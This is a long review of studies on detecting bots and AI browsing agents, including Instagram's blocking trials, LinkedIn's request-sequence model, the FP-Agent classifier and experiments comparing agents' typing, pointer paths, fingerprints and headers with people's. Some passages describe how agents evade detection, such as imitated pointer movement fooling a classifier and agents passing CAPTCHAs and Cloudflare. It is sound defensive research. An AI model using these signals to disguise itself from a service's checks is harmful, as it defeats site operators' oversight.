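Every service reacted when Instagram blocked follows. Boostgram reduced its activity to just below the limit almost at once, then kept testing where the limit was. The speed suggested that the adjustment was automated, and the researchers found publicly available code for one of the services with a routine for recognising blocks. None of the services reacted to delayed removal, although it cancelled the same share of their actions as blocking did. When Instagram blocked likes, only Hublaagram responded, after about three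 weeks.

The services may have overlooked delayed removal because it affected so few customers, so the researchers extended the treatment to 90% of accounts, with a week of delayed removal followed by a week of blocking. The services again ignored the removals and adapted to the blocks. Blocking stayed in place for likes, and over the following months all the services moved their likes to other networks. One spread its likes across a large set of intermediary computers. One group of services later moved its follows back to the network where Instagram was quietly removing them.

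An immediate block shows the operator which actions the platform can recognise, while a delayed response does not. The trial is good evidence for this because it compared the two responses on the same services over the same weeks. The lesson is harder to apply to agents, because Instagram can undo a follow the next day with little harm, while a bank may be unable to recover a payment. A bank could perhaps record a suspected agent session without intervening and use the record to improve its detector, but it would have to accept the risk of letting the session continue.

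Instagram also began asking users who had shared their login details with such apps to change their passwords (Fortune, 2018). A new password shuts out a company that logs in from elsewhere, but not an agent in the owner's own browser.

### LinkedIn's model of request sequences

A limit on likes and follows is useful only against services that sell them. LinkedIn wanted a method that it could apply to different kinds of abuse without designing new measurements for each, and had one in production by 2021 (Verbus, 2021, *Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity*). LinkedIn used it to find logged-in accounts that scraped profiles, which means using software to copy their information in bulk. According to Microsoft's patent on the model, *Deep learning to detect abusive sequences of user activity in online network*, some of these accounts are fake and others belong to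 real users who automate their behaviour with browser extensions. Such extensions work inside the owner's browser session, as several of today's agents do.

When a member uses LinkedIn, her browser sends the server a request for each page and for many of the items on it. The model converts these requests into numbers:

1. It replaces each specific address with a general label. The addresses of two different people's profiles both become "profile view".
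2. It ranks the labels by how often all LinkedIn users made that type of request over a recent period, for example four days. If profile views are the third most common type, each one becomes a 3.
3. It keeps the numbers in their original order and separately records the time between requests.

Here are two invented sessions, with the home feed ranked 1, profile views 3, searches 5 and messages 8.

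| Session | Requests | Codes | Gaps (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member contacts a former colleague | Feed, search, profile, profile, message | 1, 5, 3, 3, 8 | 12, 9, 41, 65 |
| Extension copies profiles | Search, profile, profile, profile, profile | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The model processes the codes much as a language program processes the words of a sentence. One layer of the network scans the session for short suspicious runs, such as a series of profile views, and the next layer keeps only the strongest matches. The model then adds the time gaps and passes everything to a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. Finally, the model produces an abuse score for the whole sequence.

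A count of profile views would lose their order and timing. It would also leave out the background requests that a web page makes without the user's knowledge, which the patent includes in the sequence. A crude script that fetches only profile pages might not make these requests, which would make it easier to detect. An extension that opens the pages in a real browser would normally trigger them all, so the model would have to rely on order and timing.

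#### Learning from unusual sessions

LinkedIn needed examples of abusive and ordinary sessions to train the network. People can read a message and label it as spam, but it is much harder for them to tell from a list of page requests whether software made the requests. One version of the system therefore takes its labels from an isolation forest, a method that looks for unusual cases without needing examples already labeled as abusive.

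The method repeatedly divides a sample of sessions at random until each session stands alone. Suppose that one session contains 900 profile views and all the others contain between 0 and 60. A random cut between 0 and 900 has a 93% chance of separating that session from the rest in one step. A session with 20 views normally needs many more cuts. The method repeats this over many random trees and calculates

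$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(N)}$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate session $x$, and $c(N)$ is the number expected for a typical case in a sample of $N$. For 256 sessions, $c(N)$ is about 10.2. A session that takes 4 cuts on average has a score of 0.76, and one that takes 12 has a score of 0.44. The higher the score, the more unusual the session.

An unusual session need not involve software. A recruiter who reads hundreds of profiles in an afternoon may get a high score, and a program that looks at three may get a low one. If the labels repeat these mistakes, the neural network can learn them, and it will appear more accurate than it is when engineers test it against labels from the same source. Verbus (2021) acknowledges in the slides for *Preventing Abuse Using Unsupervised Outlier Detection* that there are few reliable labels for training or evaluation. The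 patent does not give the rate at which the model flags real people by mistake, which would be difficult to establish without reliable labels.

### From mass automation to a single errand

The earlier programs were useful to their owners because they repeated the same actions many times. Glider had to kill many monsters to earn a few dollars. On the researchers' test accounts, Instagram users returned only about 10 to 16% of follows, so gaining 1,000 followers took roughly 6,000 to 10,000 attempts. A service could not reduce this activity much without giving its customers less of what they had paid for. An agent that pays one electricity bill does not need to repeat actions this way, so a limit at the 99th percentile of customers' activity would not affect it. Activity volume remains a useful signal when the owner gives an agent a bulk task, such as collecting hundreds of profiles.

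Instagram could look for thousands of accounts operated from a handful of networks, but this signal also depends on the product. Cloud agents may produce a similar pattern because one provider's machines serve many customers, while local agents don't, because they are spread over their owners' home connections.

The order of requests can be informative even when there are few of them. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, makes this argument about attackers who work slowly to stay below volume limits. But the order helps only if software does the task differently from a person. In the LinkedIn example, an agent that the member asks to contact her former colleague might search for him, open two profiles and send a message. The codes would again be 1, 5, 3, 3, 8. An agent that took an odd route, or repeatedly went back to check a page, would be easier to notice, and other customers'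 agents of the same make might behave the same way. A service could look for that similarity even if each customer used the agent only once.

The timing of requests probably remains a more useful signal than their order. A browsing agent waits for its model before each step, so the gaps between its requests depend partly on how quickly the model responds, while a person's depend more on how much there is to read. If the agent in the LinkedIn example waited about six seconds before every step, whether the page was long or short, that regularity could expose it even though the codes matched. LinkedIn's design already accepts such gaps as input and does not need pointer or keyboard measurements. But a short task produces only a few gaps, a slow connection can distort them, and a faster model would change them.

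In the log, a scheduled task can appear as actions repeated at exactly six every morning, and an agent working in a background tab can appear as two unrelated tasks advancing at the same time in one session. Either pattern would be unusual for many people, but some customers get up at six and others habitually work in several tabs, so a service would have to compare the activity with the account's own past. It would also have to exclude payments and data transfers that the customer scheduled through the service's own tools, which are equally regular but don't involve an agent.

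The Instagram researchers' use of test accounts would also suit a bank or website, which could record the request sequences of commercial agents running ordinary errands in its own accounts. It would then have sessions known to come from software, which LinkedIn largely lacked. It would need many more than ten accounts for each product, because the Instagram services performed only a few types of action, while a browsing agent can perform almost any errand the site allows. It would also need recordings of people doing the same errands, or its model might learn to recognise bill payments rather than agents.

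## The FP-Agent experiment: seven browsing agents against 56 people

A service can measure how agents and people differ by recording both doing the same tasks. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, did this on a website they built, in a study released in May 2026. They had seven browsing agents and 56 students carry out three tasks, then trained a classifier, FP-Agent, to distinguish the agents from the students and from one another. Five of the agents ran in browsers on the researchers' own computers, so the study offers some evidence about agents that run on an account owner's machine.

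### The tasks and the classifier

Scripts on the website read the properties of each visitor's browser and recorded keyboard, pointer and scroll events with their times. The three tasks covered common things people do on websites:

- **Flight booking:** choose a flight from San Francisco to New York using a date picker and menus, then fill in invented traveller and payment details.
- **Shopping:** search for keyboards, filter for those under $50, and put the first three in the cart.
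- **Forum:** read a discussion about AI chatbots and post a summary as a reply.

The local agents were OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source tools Browser Use and Skyvern. The other two, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, ran in the cloud. Each agent completed 1,000 runs. The students completed 546 runs on their own computers, nearly ten each, for extra course credit. The agent runs outnumber the human runs by almost thirteen to one, but they come from only seven products repeating the same instructions on a few machines.

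Wang and colleagues reduced each run to 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. Of the behavioural features, 24 describe the pointer, 16 the typing and 10 the scrolling. They summarise the run with measures such as the median time keys were held down, the number of times a field's contents changed, or whether anything was pasted. None measures the pause between one action and the next, so the results did not draw on the regular wait for a model's reply, which might expose an agent in a log of requests.

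The classifier used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might check whether the run contains a paste, then whether the median hold time is under 20 milliseconds, and raise or lower each group's score based on the answers. The run gets the label of the group with the highest total score. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the runs and tested on the other 20%, about 1,400 agent runs and 109 human ones. They trained one version on browser features, one on behaviour and one on both.

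### How the agents pointed, typed and scrolled

When a student moved the pointer to a button, the browser recorded a stream of positions along the way. None of the seven agents moved the pointer continuously between clicks. An agent's click produced a single movement event, already at the button, followed immediately by the press and release. Glider, the World of Warcraft bot, did move the pointer along a line, usually a perfectly straight one. Because the FP-Agent agents produced no such line, the researchers could distinguish them from the students without analyzing curvature in detail.

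The agents also entered text in ways that the students did not. The table gives average timings in milliseconds, with the standard deviation of the hold time in brackets.

| Group | How text entered a field | Gap between keys | Key hold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Typing | 120.4 | 97.5 (27.1) |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 | 52.9 (0.5) |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for up to 20 characters, direct filling for the rest | 9.5 | 11.3 (0.6) |
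| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 | 10.2 (0.9) |
| Claude | Direct filling, or keystrokes when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 (0.2) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 (34.5) |
| Comet | Pasting | None | 3.0 (1.7) |
| Atlas | Pasting | None | None |

The agents and students differ most clearly in the gaps between keys. Even Skyvern, the slowest of the agents that typed, pressed its keys more than ten times as fast as the students. Hold times separate the two groups less clearly. Manus held its keys for about 53 milliseconds, as a quick human typist might, but with a standard deviation of half a millisecond. ChatGPT Agent's hold times fall within the human range and vary even more than the students' do, because they come from the Ctrl+V shortcut, in which Ctrl goes down before V and comes up after it. A detector that used only hold times could fail to flag either agent for at least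 a few keystrokes.

Wang and colleagues express the overlap between two groups as a number $r$ from −1 to 1. If one value is drawn at random from each group, $r$ is the chance that the first is larger minus the chance that it is smaller. When they compared people with agents, $r$ was 1.00 for the gap between keys, so there was practically no overlap. It was 0.98 for hold time, so the person's value was larger in about 99 of 100 pairs. It was 0.67 for scroll duration (about 83 pairs in 100) and 0.39 for scroll distance (about 70 in 100).

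Some of the timings come directly from the agents' code. Skyvern fills in all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, close to the measured 9.5. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and holds each key down for 1, but the website recorded 5.3 and 10.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the browser, which can hold back events while it redraws the page and then deliver several in a burst. The recorded timing therefore depends partly on how busy the browser is, so a rule that relied on Browser Use's exact values might fail on a slower laptop. A rule that looked for gaps far shorter than human ones would be safer.

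Instructions can also change an agent's typing. Claude normally filled a field in one step, with no keystrokes. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Only Claude switched methods, and its typing was then the fastest in the study, with less than a millisecond between keystrokes and less than a millisecond holding each key. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet kept pasting. An owner could therefore change part of an agent's trace by wording a request differently, without meaning to hide anything.

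Corrections were a poor sign of a human typist, because Manus and Skyvern used the delete key about as often as the students did. Manus pressed it before filling in a field, probably to clear the field. Skyvern typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another with the same meaning, possibly because its model had proposed several versions.

Scrolling was more useful for telling the agents apart than for telling them from people. Every agent moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the same positions, while Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent tended to move down in shorter steps, and Browser Use did both. Wang and colleagues attribute the direct jumps to agents that read the page's code and the short steps to agents that use screenshots. Skyvern does not fit this explanation well because it relies mainly on screenshots. Its jumps probably come from Playwright,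 which by default scrolls an element into view before acting on it. People's scrolls usually lasted longer and covered more distance than the agents' did, but ChatGPT Agent's exceeded people's on both measures, so a service that treated long scrolls as human would have misclassified it.

### What the scores measure

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true group, how many of its runs received each label. Two quantities follow from it. Recall is the share of a group's runs that the classifier labelled correctly. Precision is the share of runs given a label that really belonged to that group. The F1 score combines the two:

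$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the test contains 200 runs by Claude, and the classifier labels 250 runs "Claude", 180 of them correctly. Recall is 0.90 (180 of 200), precision is 0.72 (180 of 250), and F1 is 0.80. F1 is 1 only if the classifier finds every run in a group and gives that group's label to no other run. The average F1 across groups was as follows.

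| Features | Seven agents | Seven agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

F1 doesn't measure false alarms, because it also counts confusion between agents as a mistake. A Claude run labelled as Browser Use lowers the score, even though either label would correctly identify the operator as software. For a bank, the useful part of the confusion matrix is the row for people. The combined classifier made no mistakes, so it labelled none of the roughly 109 human test runs as an agent. The behavioural classifier's scores are consistent with a single mistake among about 1,500 runs. That mistake must have been between two agents, because labelling even one human run as an agent would have lowered average recall to about 0.9989, and the published figure is 0.9994. The false alarm rate in the test was therefore zero for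 both classifiers, but 109 runs by students can't rule out a rate that would trouble a bank with millions of customers.

More surprisingly, the browser classifier also recognised every human run. The seven agents averaged 0.797, and adding people as an eighth group with a score of exactly 1 raised the average to 0.822. All its mistakes were among Atlas, Browser Use and Claude.

#### Shared computers and shared fingerprints

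Those three agents had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. All three reported the Mac's screen resolution of 1440 by 900 pixels, and on a Windows computer Claude and Browser Use reported that computer's resolution of 1536 by 864. Atlas ran only on the Mac, so the Mac fingerprint appeared in all of its runs but in only some of the others'. The classifier learned that this fingerprint usually meant Atlas, so it labeled the other two agents as Atlas too.

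The students avoided this confusion because they used different computers. They produced 57 distinct fingerprints, none of which matched an agent's. Wang and colleagues warn that this does not show that people and agents would never share a fingerprint in practice. An agent running on a customer's laptop would normally share the customer's fingerprint. The perfect score for people therefore resulted from the students and agents using different computers. A student who owned the same model of Mac, with the same settings, might have been labelled as Atlas on every visit.

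Some agents did have distinctive fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. It sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V. Manus reported 4 gigabytes of memory, no installed fonts and, nearly always, a Linux system. Both agents run in the cloud, so a service might have noticed the unfamiliar device anyway.

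Among the local agents, Skyvern replaced some of the computer's properties with fixed values. On a Mac set to Los Angeles time, it reported New York time and a larger screen. Comet's text measurements on the Mac were larger than the other agents'. A bank that knew a customer's usual fingerprint could notice such changes, but the customer could cause similar ones by plugging in a monitor, enlarging her text or travelling. Claude and Browser Use left no such differences for the classifier to find.

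### The same students in training and test

A false alarm rate for new customers has to be measured on people whose runs weren't used to train the classifier. Wang and colleagues report an 80–20 split between training and test data but don't mention keeping each student's runs together, so many students probably had runs in both sets. Students averaged nearly ten runs each, and if the researchers assigned runs at random, roughly nine in ten students with ten runs would have had some in both sets.

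The overlap matters most for the browser features. The 56 students had 57 fingerprints among them, so a fingerprint nearly identifies a student, and the classifier could have learned which laptops belonged to people.

The students' privacy protections may also have left a less obvious clue in the browser features. The researchers gave the students a separate version of the website, which disguised their internet addresses and switched off scripts that collected identifying information. If any of the 418 browser features depended on those scripts, a missing value would have shown that the visitor was a student. The ethics statement does not list the scripts, so it's hard to judge whether this affected the classifier.

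Behaviour is less exposed to both problems. The classifier could separate the two groups without relying on any particular student's movements, because all the students moved the pointer and none of the agents did. It would probably have done about as well if the data had been split by student. That split would still have been a better test, because it could have revealed a student who worked mainly from the keyboard or pasted everything. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) split its human data this way, using eight participants for training and four others for testing, and all four of its models correctly classified the 24 human test visits. The stricter method is evidently practical, though four people are a very small sample.

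### An unfamiliar task, and the first few minutes

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. The scores below are again F1.

| Task left out of training | Behaviour | Behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Classification based on behaviour alone did much worse than in the first test, partly because many features depend on the task. Booking a flight involves many short fields, so the page registers many changes, while a forum reply is one long text. Claude used keystrokes only in the forum task. A classifier trained on the other two tasks would have learned that Claude never types, then been tested on forum runs in which it did. Skyvern normally typed short entries key by key, but entered most of its forum reply all at once.

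The averages do not show how many of these mistakes involved people. Every mistake could have been one agent confused with another, and the clearest difference between people and agents, the missing pointer path, should remain when the task changes. But the classifier may not have used that difference. If a paste or the number of changed fields was enough to sort the training runs, the classifier could have used that instead and made errors on a new task. Separate figures for the human runs would have shown whether a bank's customers would face more false alarms when they did something unusual.

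Wang and colleagues take the smaller drop in the last column as a sign that browser features help when the task is new. They do in this data, because each agent used the same computers from one task to the next, and the students presumably did too. A classifier that couldn't classify the behaviour could still recognise the computer. Browser features would be of little help in detecting an agent on the laptop the customer has always used, so the column for behaviour alone is a better guide to that case, even though its results look much less impressive.

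A bank could avoid part of the problem by training on its own pages, since it knows which tasks its site offers. But it would need new recordings whenever it redesigned a form, and customers would still do some tasks that nobody had recorded.

Wang and colleagues also tested how soon the classifier could reach a decision by giving it the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. The score for behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes, and the score for behaviour combined with browser features levelled off after about one. The browser features again gave the combination an advantage, because they are complete as soon as the page loads. Three minutes is fast enough to interrupt an agent copying hundreds of profiles, but an agent paying a single bill could finish sooner. A bank might therefore have to hold the payment until it had collected enough data,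 or accept a less certain result.

### Cloudflare's free controls

To compare FP-Agent with an existing tool, the researchers put their website behind Cloudflare's free bot management. They turned on AI Crawl Control, which lets a site's owner write rules against particular AI crawlers and assistants, and Block AI Bots, a single switch against AI crawlers in general. Then they had each agent attempt the three tasks.

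Only Manus was blocked completely, and the other six agents finished the tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests associated with Claude and Comet, but their IP addresses showed that they came from the agent companies' servers, not the browsers doing the tasks. It also blocked some requests from ChatGPT Agent, which still finished the tasks.

Manus was probably blocked because it had identified itself. Cloudflare lists it in a directory of verified bots, which are automated visitors whose operators have declared them. (Verified bots have nothing to do with verified accounts.) Some agents can also prove their identity through Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which software attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests. But taking part is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that don't. A service that relies on agents to identify themselves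 will miss these four, even when their owners would willingly declare them.

FP-Agent detected seven agents and Cloudflare detected one, but this comparison makes Cloudflare's free controls look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues had trained FP-Agent on about 800 runs by each of the seven agents. Cloudflare's controls had no such preparation, and they deal mainly with crawlers that collect pages. The test also covered only the free service, and Cloudflare has since introduced a product that tracks behaviour over a whole session. Still, the test shows that a website owner who switched on both free controls in early 2026 could easily have believed that agents were blocked when most of them were not.

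### From the test website to an owner's account

The students and agents had no accounts or history on the website. FP-Agent compares a run with people in general, so it addresses only whether software is operating the browser. Its behavioural results should still carry over fairly well to an agent working in the owner's browser. The extension determines how Claude clicks and fills in fields, and the owner would install the same one the researchers did. The bank's scripts could look for a click without a pointer path whether the laptop was new to the bank or had been in use for years. FP-Agent is better evidence here than the keystroke studies, because the impostors in those studies were people.

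Sessions in which an agent and a person both control the browser would be harder to detect, but the experiment contained none. In the flight task, the researchers made handovers less likely by telling the agents not to wait for permission before any step, including the payment page, where a commercial agent might otherwise ask its owner to take over.

FP-Agent's features also suit sessions with a single operator. Suppose an owner types 30 characters, holding each key for about 97 milliseconds, and her agent types 10, holding each for about 11. The session's median hold time would come from her keystrokes, and her pointer movements would give the session a normal range of curvature. The classifier would have to give the whole session one of eight labels, and it might well choose "human" even though the agent had filled in the payment.

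A service could judge each click separately instead. An agent's click without a path would then stand out even if the owner had moved the pointer normally a minute earlier. But people can also activate a button without moving a pointer to it. A tap on a touchscreen has no path, and neither does pressing Enter when a button is already selected. Someone who cannot use a mouse may do everything from the keyboard, and someone who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once, so in these respects they resemble the agents more than the students do.

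Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample. An older customer who typed slowly would look even less like an agent, because the agents' gaps between keystrokes were so short, but one who used a tablet would lack the pointer path that marked the students as human. The study has no group of older or disabled users from which to estimate either effect. The students' tasks also couldn't show how often ordinary customers paste, although the presence of a paste was the most important behavioural feature in the combined classifier. A student inventing a passenger's name has nothing to paste, but a customer paying an invoice often has an account number to copy.

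The last gap is that FP-Agent has no label for agents outside the seven, so it must give them one of its eight labels. If it labels a new agent "Skyvern", a bank still learns that software is operating the account, but if it labels the agent "human", the agent goes undetected. Wang and colleagues expect some of the differences between people and agents to hold for other products, and later tests partly support this. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), the published classifier labelled no session as human when automated browsers used their default input. When the study added software that imitates human pointer movement, the classifier usually labelled the sessions as human, even when the imitation was not faithful to how people move.

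## Which signals give agents away: further experiments of 2026

Wang and colleagues showed that behaviour could distinguish agents from people even when several agents shared a browser fingerprint. But each product they tested combined a language model with its own software to carry out the model's commands, so it was hard to tell which of the two had left a given trace. Other groups ran related experiments in 2026 with different agents, websites and signals. Their results help identify what a service could still detect when an agent works in the owner's browser.

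### Classifiers trained without agents

Bot detectors have traditionally used two labels, human and bot. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, researchers in Munich tested how such detectors label an agent. They trained four classifiers on sessions by people and simulated bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated Chrome through Playwright. A session scoring above 0.5 counted as a bot's.

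| Classifier | How it works | Agent sessions labelled human | Average bot score for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | A simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.63 |
| SAINT | A neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest | Independent decision trees that vote | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | Trees fitted in sequence to earlier errors | 0% | 0.90 |

A classifier with only two labels, human and bot, must assign one of them even to a session that resembles neither group. For example, the share of clicks that followed a sudden jump of the pointer averaged about 5% for people and 55% for one of the three kinds of simulated bot. For Claude it was exactly zero, because Playwright produced no such jumps. A classifier that had learned to associate jumps with bots could therefore have counted their absence as evidence of a person.

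The researchers then added "agent" as a third label and included agent sessions in the training data. They trained three types of classifier ten times each on different random splits. All 30 classifiers recognised every agent session in their test data, and none labelled a person or a bot as an agent.

The Munich researchers attribute the earlier errors to the lack of a separate label for agents, but the lack of agents in the training data seems a better explanation. XGBoost used the same two labels and missed no agents, although the researchers consider its success brittle because it relied on coincidences such as absent scroll events. They also acknowledge that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data included agents labelled as bots. A separate label is still useful to a bank that wants to block bots but allow its customers' agents, because a detector that labels both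 as bots can't distinguish them.

The miss rates of 30 to 39% are a poor guide to how many agents a commercial detector would miss. Different simulated bots would probably have produced different rates, because the classifiers were trained on the bots as well as on the people. The researchers argue that the rates don't depend on the simulated bots, because the people and the agents were real.

The classifiers with three labels still mislabelled some human test sessions, on average 1.5% for SAINT and 0.7% for gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. The wrong label was always "bot", so the false alarm rate for the agent label alone was zero, but a bank that blocked sessions labelled "bot" would still block some real customers.

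### The automation interface and the model

The Munich researchers had expected the model's reasoning to expose the agent through a rhythm of waits and quick bursts of action. They designed four measurements of this rhythm, including the variation in the gaps between actions and the time before the first action. Starting with 17 measurements, they then repeatedly removed the one that mattered least. All four rhythm measurements were gone by the tenth removal, but the classifier still recognised every agent.

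The classifier recognised all the agents from two measurements, the number of pointer-movement events per second and the variation in how long the mouse button was held down. Playwright produced few or no movement events and completed each click in under 2 milliseconds. People typically held the button for about 110 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 30. Using only these two measurements, the classifier labelled no person or simulated bot as an agent, but it confused people with bots often enough to lower the average F1 across the three groups to 0.904. The best set of five measurements raised this to 0.991, close to the 0.995 for all 17. The extra measurements mostly helped separate people from bots, so a bank concerned only with agents might need very few.

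A classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path labelled every session as an agent's, so it caught every agent but also misclassified every person.

The researchers conclude that they were detecting the automation interface rather than the model's reasoning. As further evidence, they report that the classifier still recognised all 524 agent sessions when they made the pointer follow recorded human movements, because Playwright was still producing the clicks. This is convincing evidence that the interface leaves a trace, but weaker evidence that the model leaves none. A classifier can do without a measurement when others carry enough information, and the study included only one model and one interface.

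Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, varied the model but kept the interface the same. Fourteen models looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon through one program, which turned their decisions into Playwright commands. A script recorded the actions, and a classifier predicted from them which model was acting. F1 for individual models ranged from 45% to 96% across the tasks, while guessing would have given about 7%. Timing was the most useful information, especially how much the gaps between actions varied. The actions therefore carry information about the model, although the Munich classifiers did not need it to separate Claude from people.

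This trace also depends on the program around the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one program and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both programs brought the average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A website would therefore need recordings of each combination of model and program it wanted to recognise.

Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the website had already identified its visitor as an agent, so they report no false alarm rate for people. Their method might help a bank tell one agent from another, but not a customer's agent from a thief's when both use the same product. They see identification mainly as a danger to users, because a hostile website that recognised the model could choose an attack known to work on it.

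#### In the owner's browser

An agent working in the owner's browser would probably leave the same trace. The Munich researchers expect to find it wherever software controls the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, including through extensions that use Chrome's "debugger" permission, such as Anthropic's. They did not test such an extension, but Wang and colleagues did, and its clicks arrived with no pointer movement leading to them. The Munich results may not apply to agents that operate the whole desktop instead of connecting to the browser.

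In a mixed session, the two Munich measurements would have the same weakness as FP-Agent's features, because they also summarise the whole session. The bank would again have to examine individual clicks, where the difference between 2 and 110 milliseconds is still obvious.

#### People solving CAPTCHAs

The main weakness of the Munich study is its human data. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, without typing or scrolling. Claude did ten other tasks, such as filling in a form, reading Wikipedia and logging in. A classifier could have scored well by learning that sessions with typing belonged to agents.

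The researchers checked for this by removing the measurements most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed and scrolling. The classifiers still recognised every agent from the remaining nine measurements of pointer movement and clicks. This rules out the crudest explanation, but pointer movement also depends on the task. Someone solving a visual puzzle may move the mouse almost constantly, while a customer reading her bank statement may leave it alone for a minute, so her rate of movement events could be as low as an agent's. Even in the CAPTCHA data, some people had low rates, and a classifier using this rate alone recognised only 70% of the agents.

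The two groups' data had also been recorded differently. The researchers logged Claude's clicks directly in the browser but had to reconstruct the people's from the public dataset. The reconstruction could have affected the variation in click duration, one of the two decisive measurements. The researchers recommend that future studies compare people and agents on the same tasks.

### What each layer adds

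Kang and colleagues built a website where people and agents did the same five exercises, such as submitting an email address and finding a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Six agents visited it 30 times each: the open-source tools AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers also recorded 30 people and three conventional crawlers. They trained a classifier on each of four layers of signals, then on all four together.

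| Layer | Accuracy | F1 for people | Would an agent in the owner's browser share it with her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 | No |
| Encryption and connection settings | 76.7% | 0.97 | Yes, almost entirely |
| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.95 | Mostly |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 | No |
| All four | 100% | 1.00 | In part |

Accuracy here means identifying the exact visitor type, so mistaking one agent for another counts as an error. The crawlers are missing from the last two rows because they did not run the scripts that recorded behaviour. The final column is an inference from how each signal arises, because the experiment did not include agents working in the participants' own browsers.

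The connection layer mainly reveals the browser and the machine. Chromium, for example, lists encryption methods in order of preference, and the order depends on whether the processor has special hardware for one of them. Browser Use and Skyvern sent one order and the other four agents sent another. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the machines that hosted the agents. An agent using the owner's browser on her laptop would send the same list as she does.

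Request headers reveal more about how the browser was set up. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents sent headers that identified their browser as headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window, and omitted the preferred language that browsers normally send. Browser Use sent a language, but 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that an ordinary browser would not. Skyvern's headers were the most like those from a person's browser. An agent running as an extension in the owner's normal Chrome window would normally not be identified as headless, and its requests would carry her language settings.

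The classifier could not reliably tell the three companies' agents apart by either connection settings or headers, and it identified no Gemini visits from either. It was much better at recognising people, but it could have been recognising their laptop, because Kang and colleagues had all 30 participants use one belonging to the research team to keep the participants' own network addresses out of the logs. Removing the features most likely to identify the source lowered the F1 score for people from 0.97 to 0.84 with connection settings and from 0.95 to 0.94 with headers. The remaining features still came from one computer, so these scores do not show how well the classifier would recognise people on their own devices.

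Request timing would be more useful when an agent works in the owner's browser, because the agent's pauses do not come from her laptop. Timing identified some agents well, with F1 scores of 0.95 for ChatGPT and 0.90 for Claude and Gemini, but the score for people was only 0.54. The regular wait for a model's reply, a promising clue in a website's request log, was therefore not enough to recognise people reliably. Kang and colleagues summarised timing with only nine numbers, such as the average gap and the request rate. A method that also accounted for the amount of text on each page might do better.

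#### The perfect score for behaviour

Behaviour on the page made up for the weaknesses of the other layers. AutoGen and Skyvern filled in fields with almost no keystrokes, while the three companies' agents pressed 40 to 70 keys on the email exercise and registered more than 150 pixels of pointer movement. That movement doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that agents click without a continuous pointer path, because two 80-pixel jumps would also add up to 160 pixels.

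The classifier may also have used whether visitors finished the exercises, since the behavioural features included signs that a visitor had completed each one. The three companies' agents and Skyvern skipped the last exercise in all 30 of their visits, while the researchers asked people to complete every exercise and monitored whether they did. A classifier could have separated those four agents from people by checking only the last exercise, without considering typing or mouse movements. A bank could not do this, because its customers do not have a fixed list of exercises to finish. Testing the classifier without the completion features would have shown how much it relied on them.

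The study was stricter than FP-Agent in one respect, because it tested the classifier only on people who were absent from its training data. Each participant made a single visit, and the researchers tested each visit with a classifier trained on the others. The classifier recognised all 30 people as human from their behaviour, though again on the same laptop.

#### The first three requests

The perfect score required data from the whole visit. After three requests, the classifier using all four layers had an average F1 of just over 60%. Opening a single web page can generate more than three requests, so this score roughly reflects the evidence available before the visitor has done anything. Kang and colleagues suggest placing a harmless page at the entrance to a site so that the classifier can collect more evidence before the visitor reaches anything sensitive. A bank's account overview could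 be such a page if the customer did something there.

Most of the early evidence came from connection settings and headers. An agent in the owner's browser would have the same settings and headers as she does, so a bank would probably do worse than 60% at this stage. Behavioural evidence would accumulate only as the agent worked.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents, some local and some in the cloud, to websites with various defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence, but connection settings, headers and browser properties distinguished all six from people and from one another, without any behavioural data. Measures intended to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

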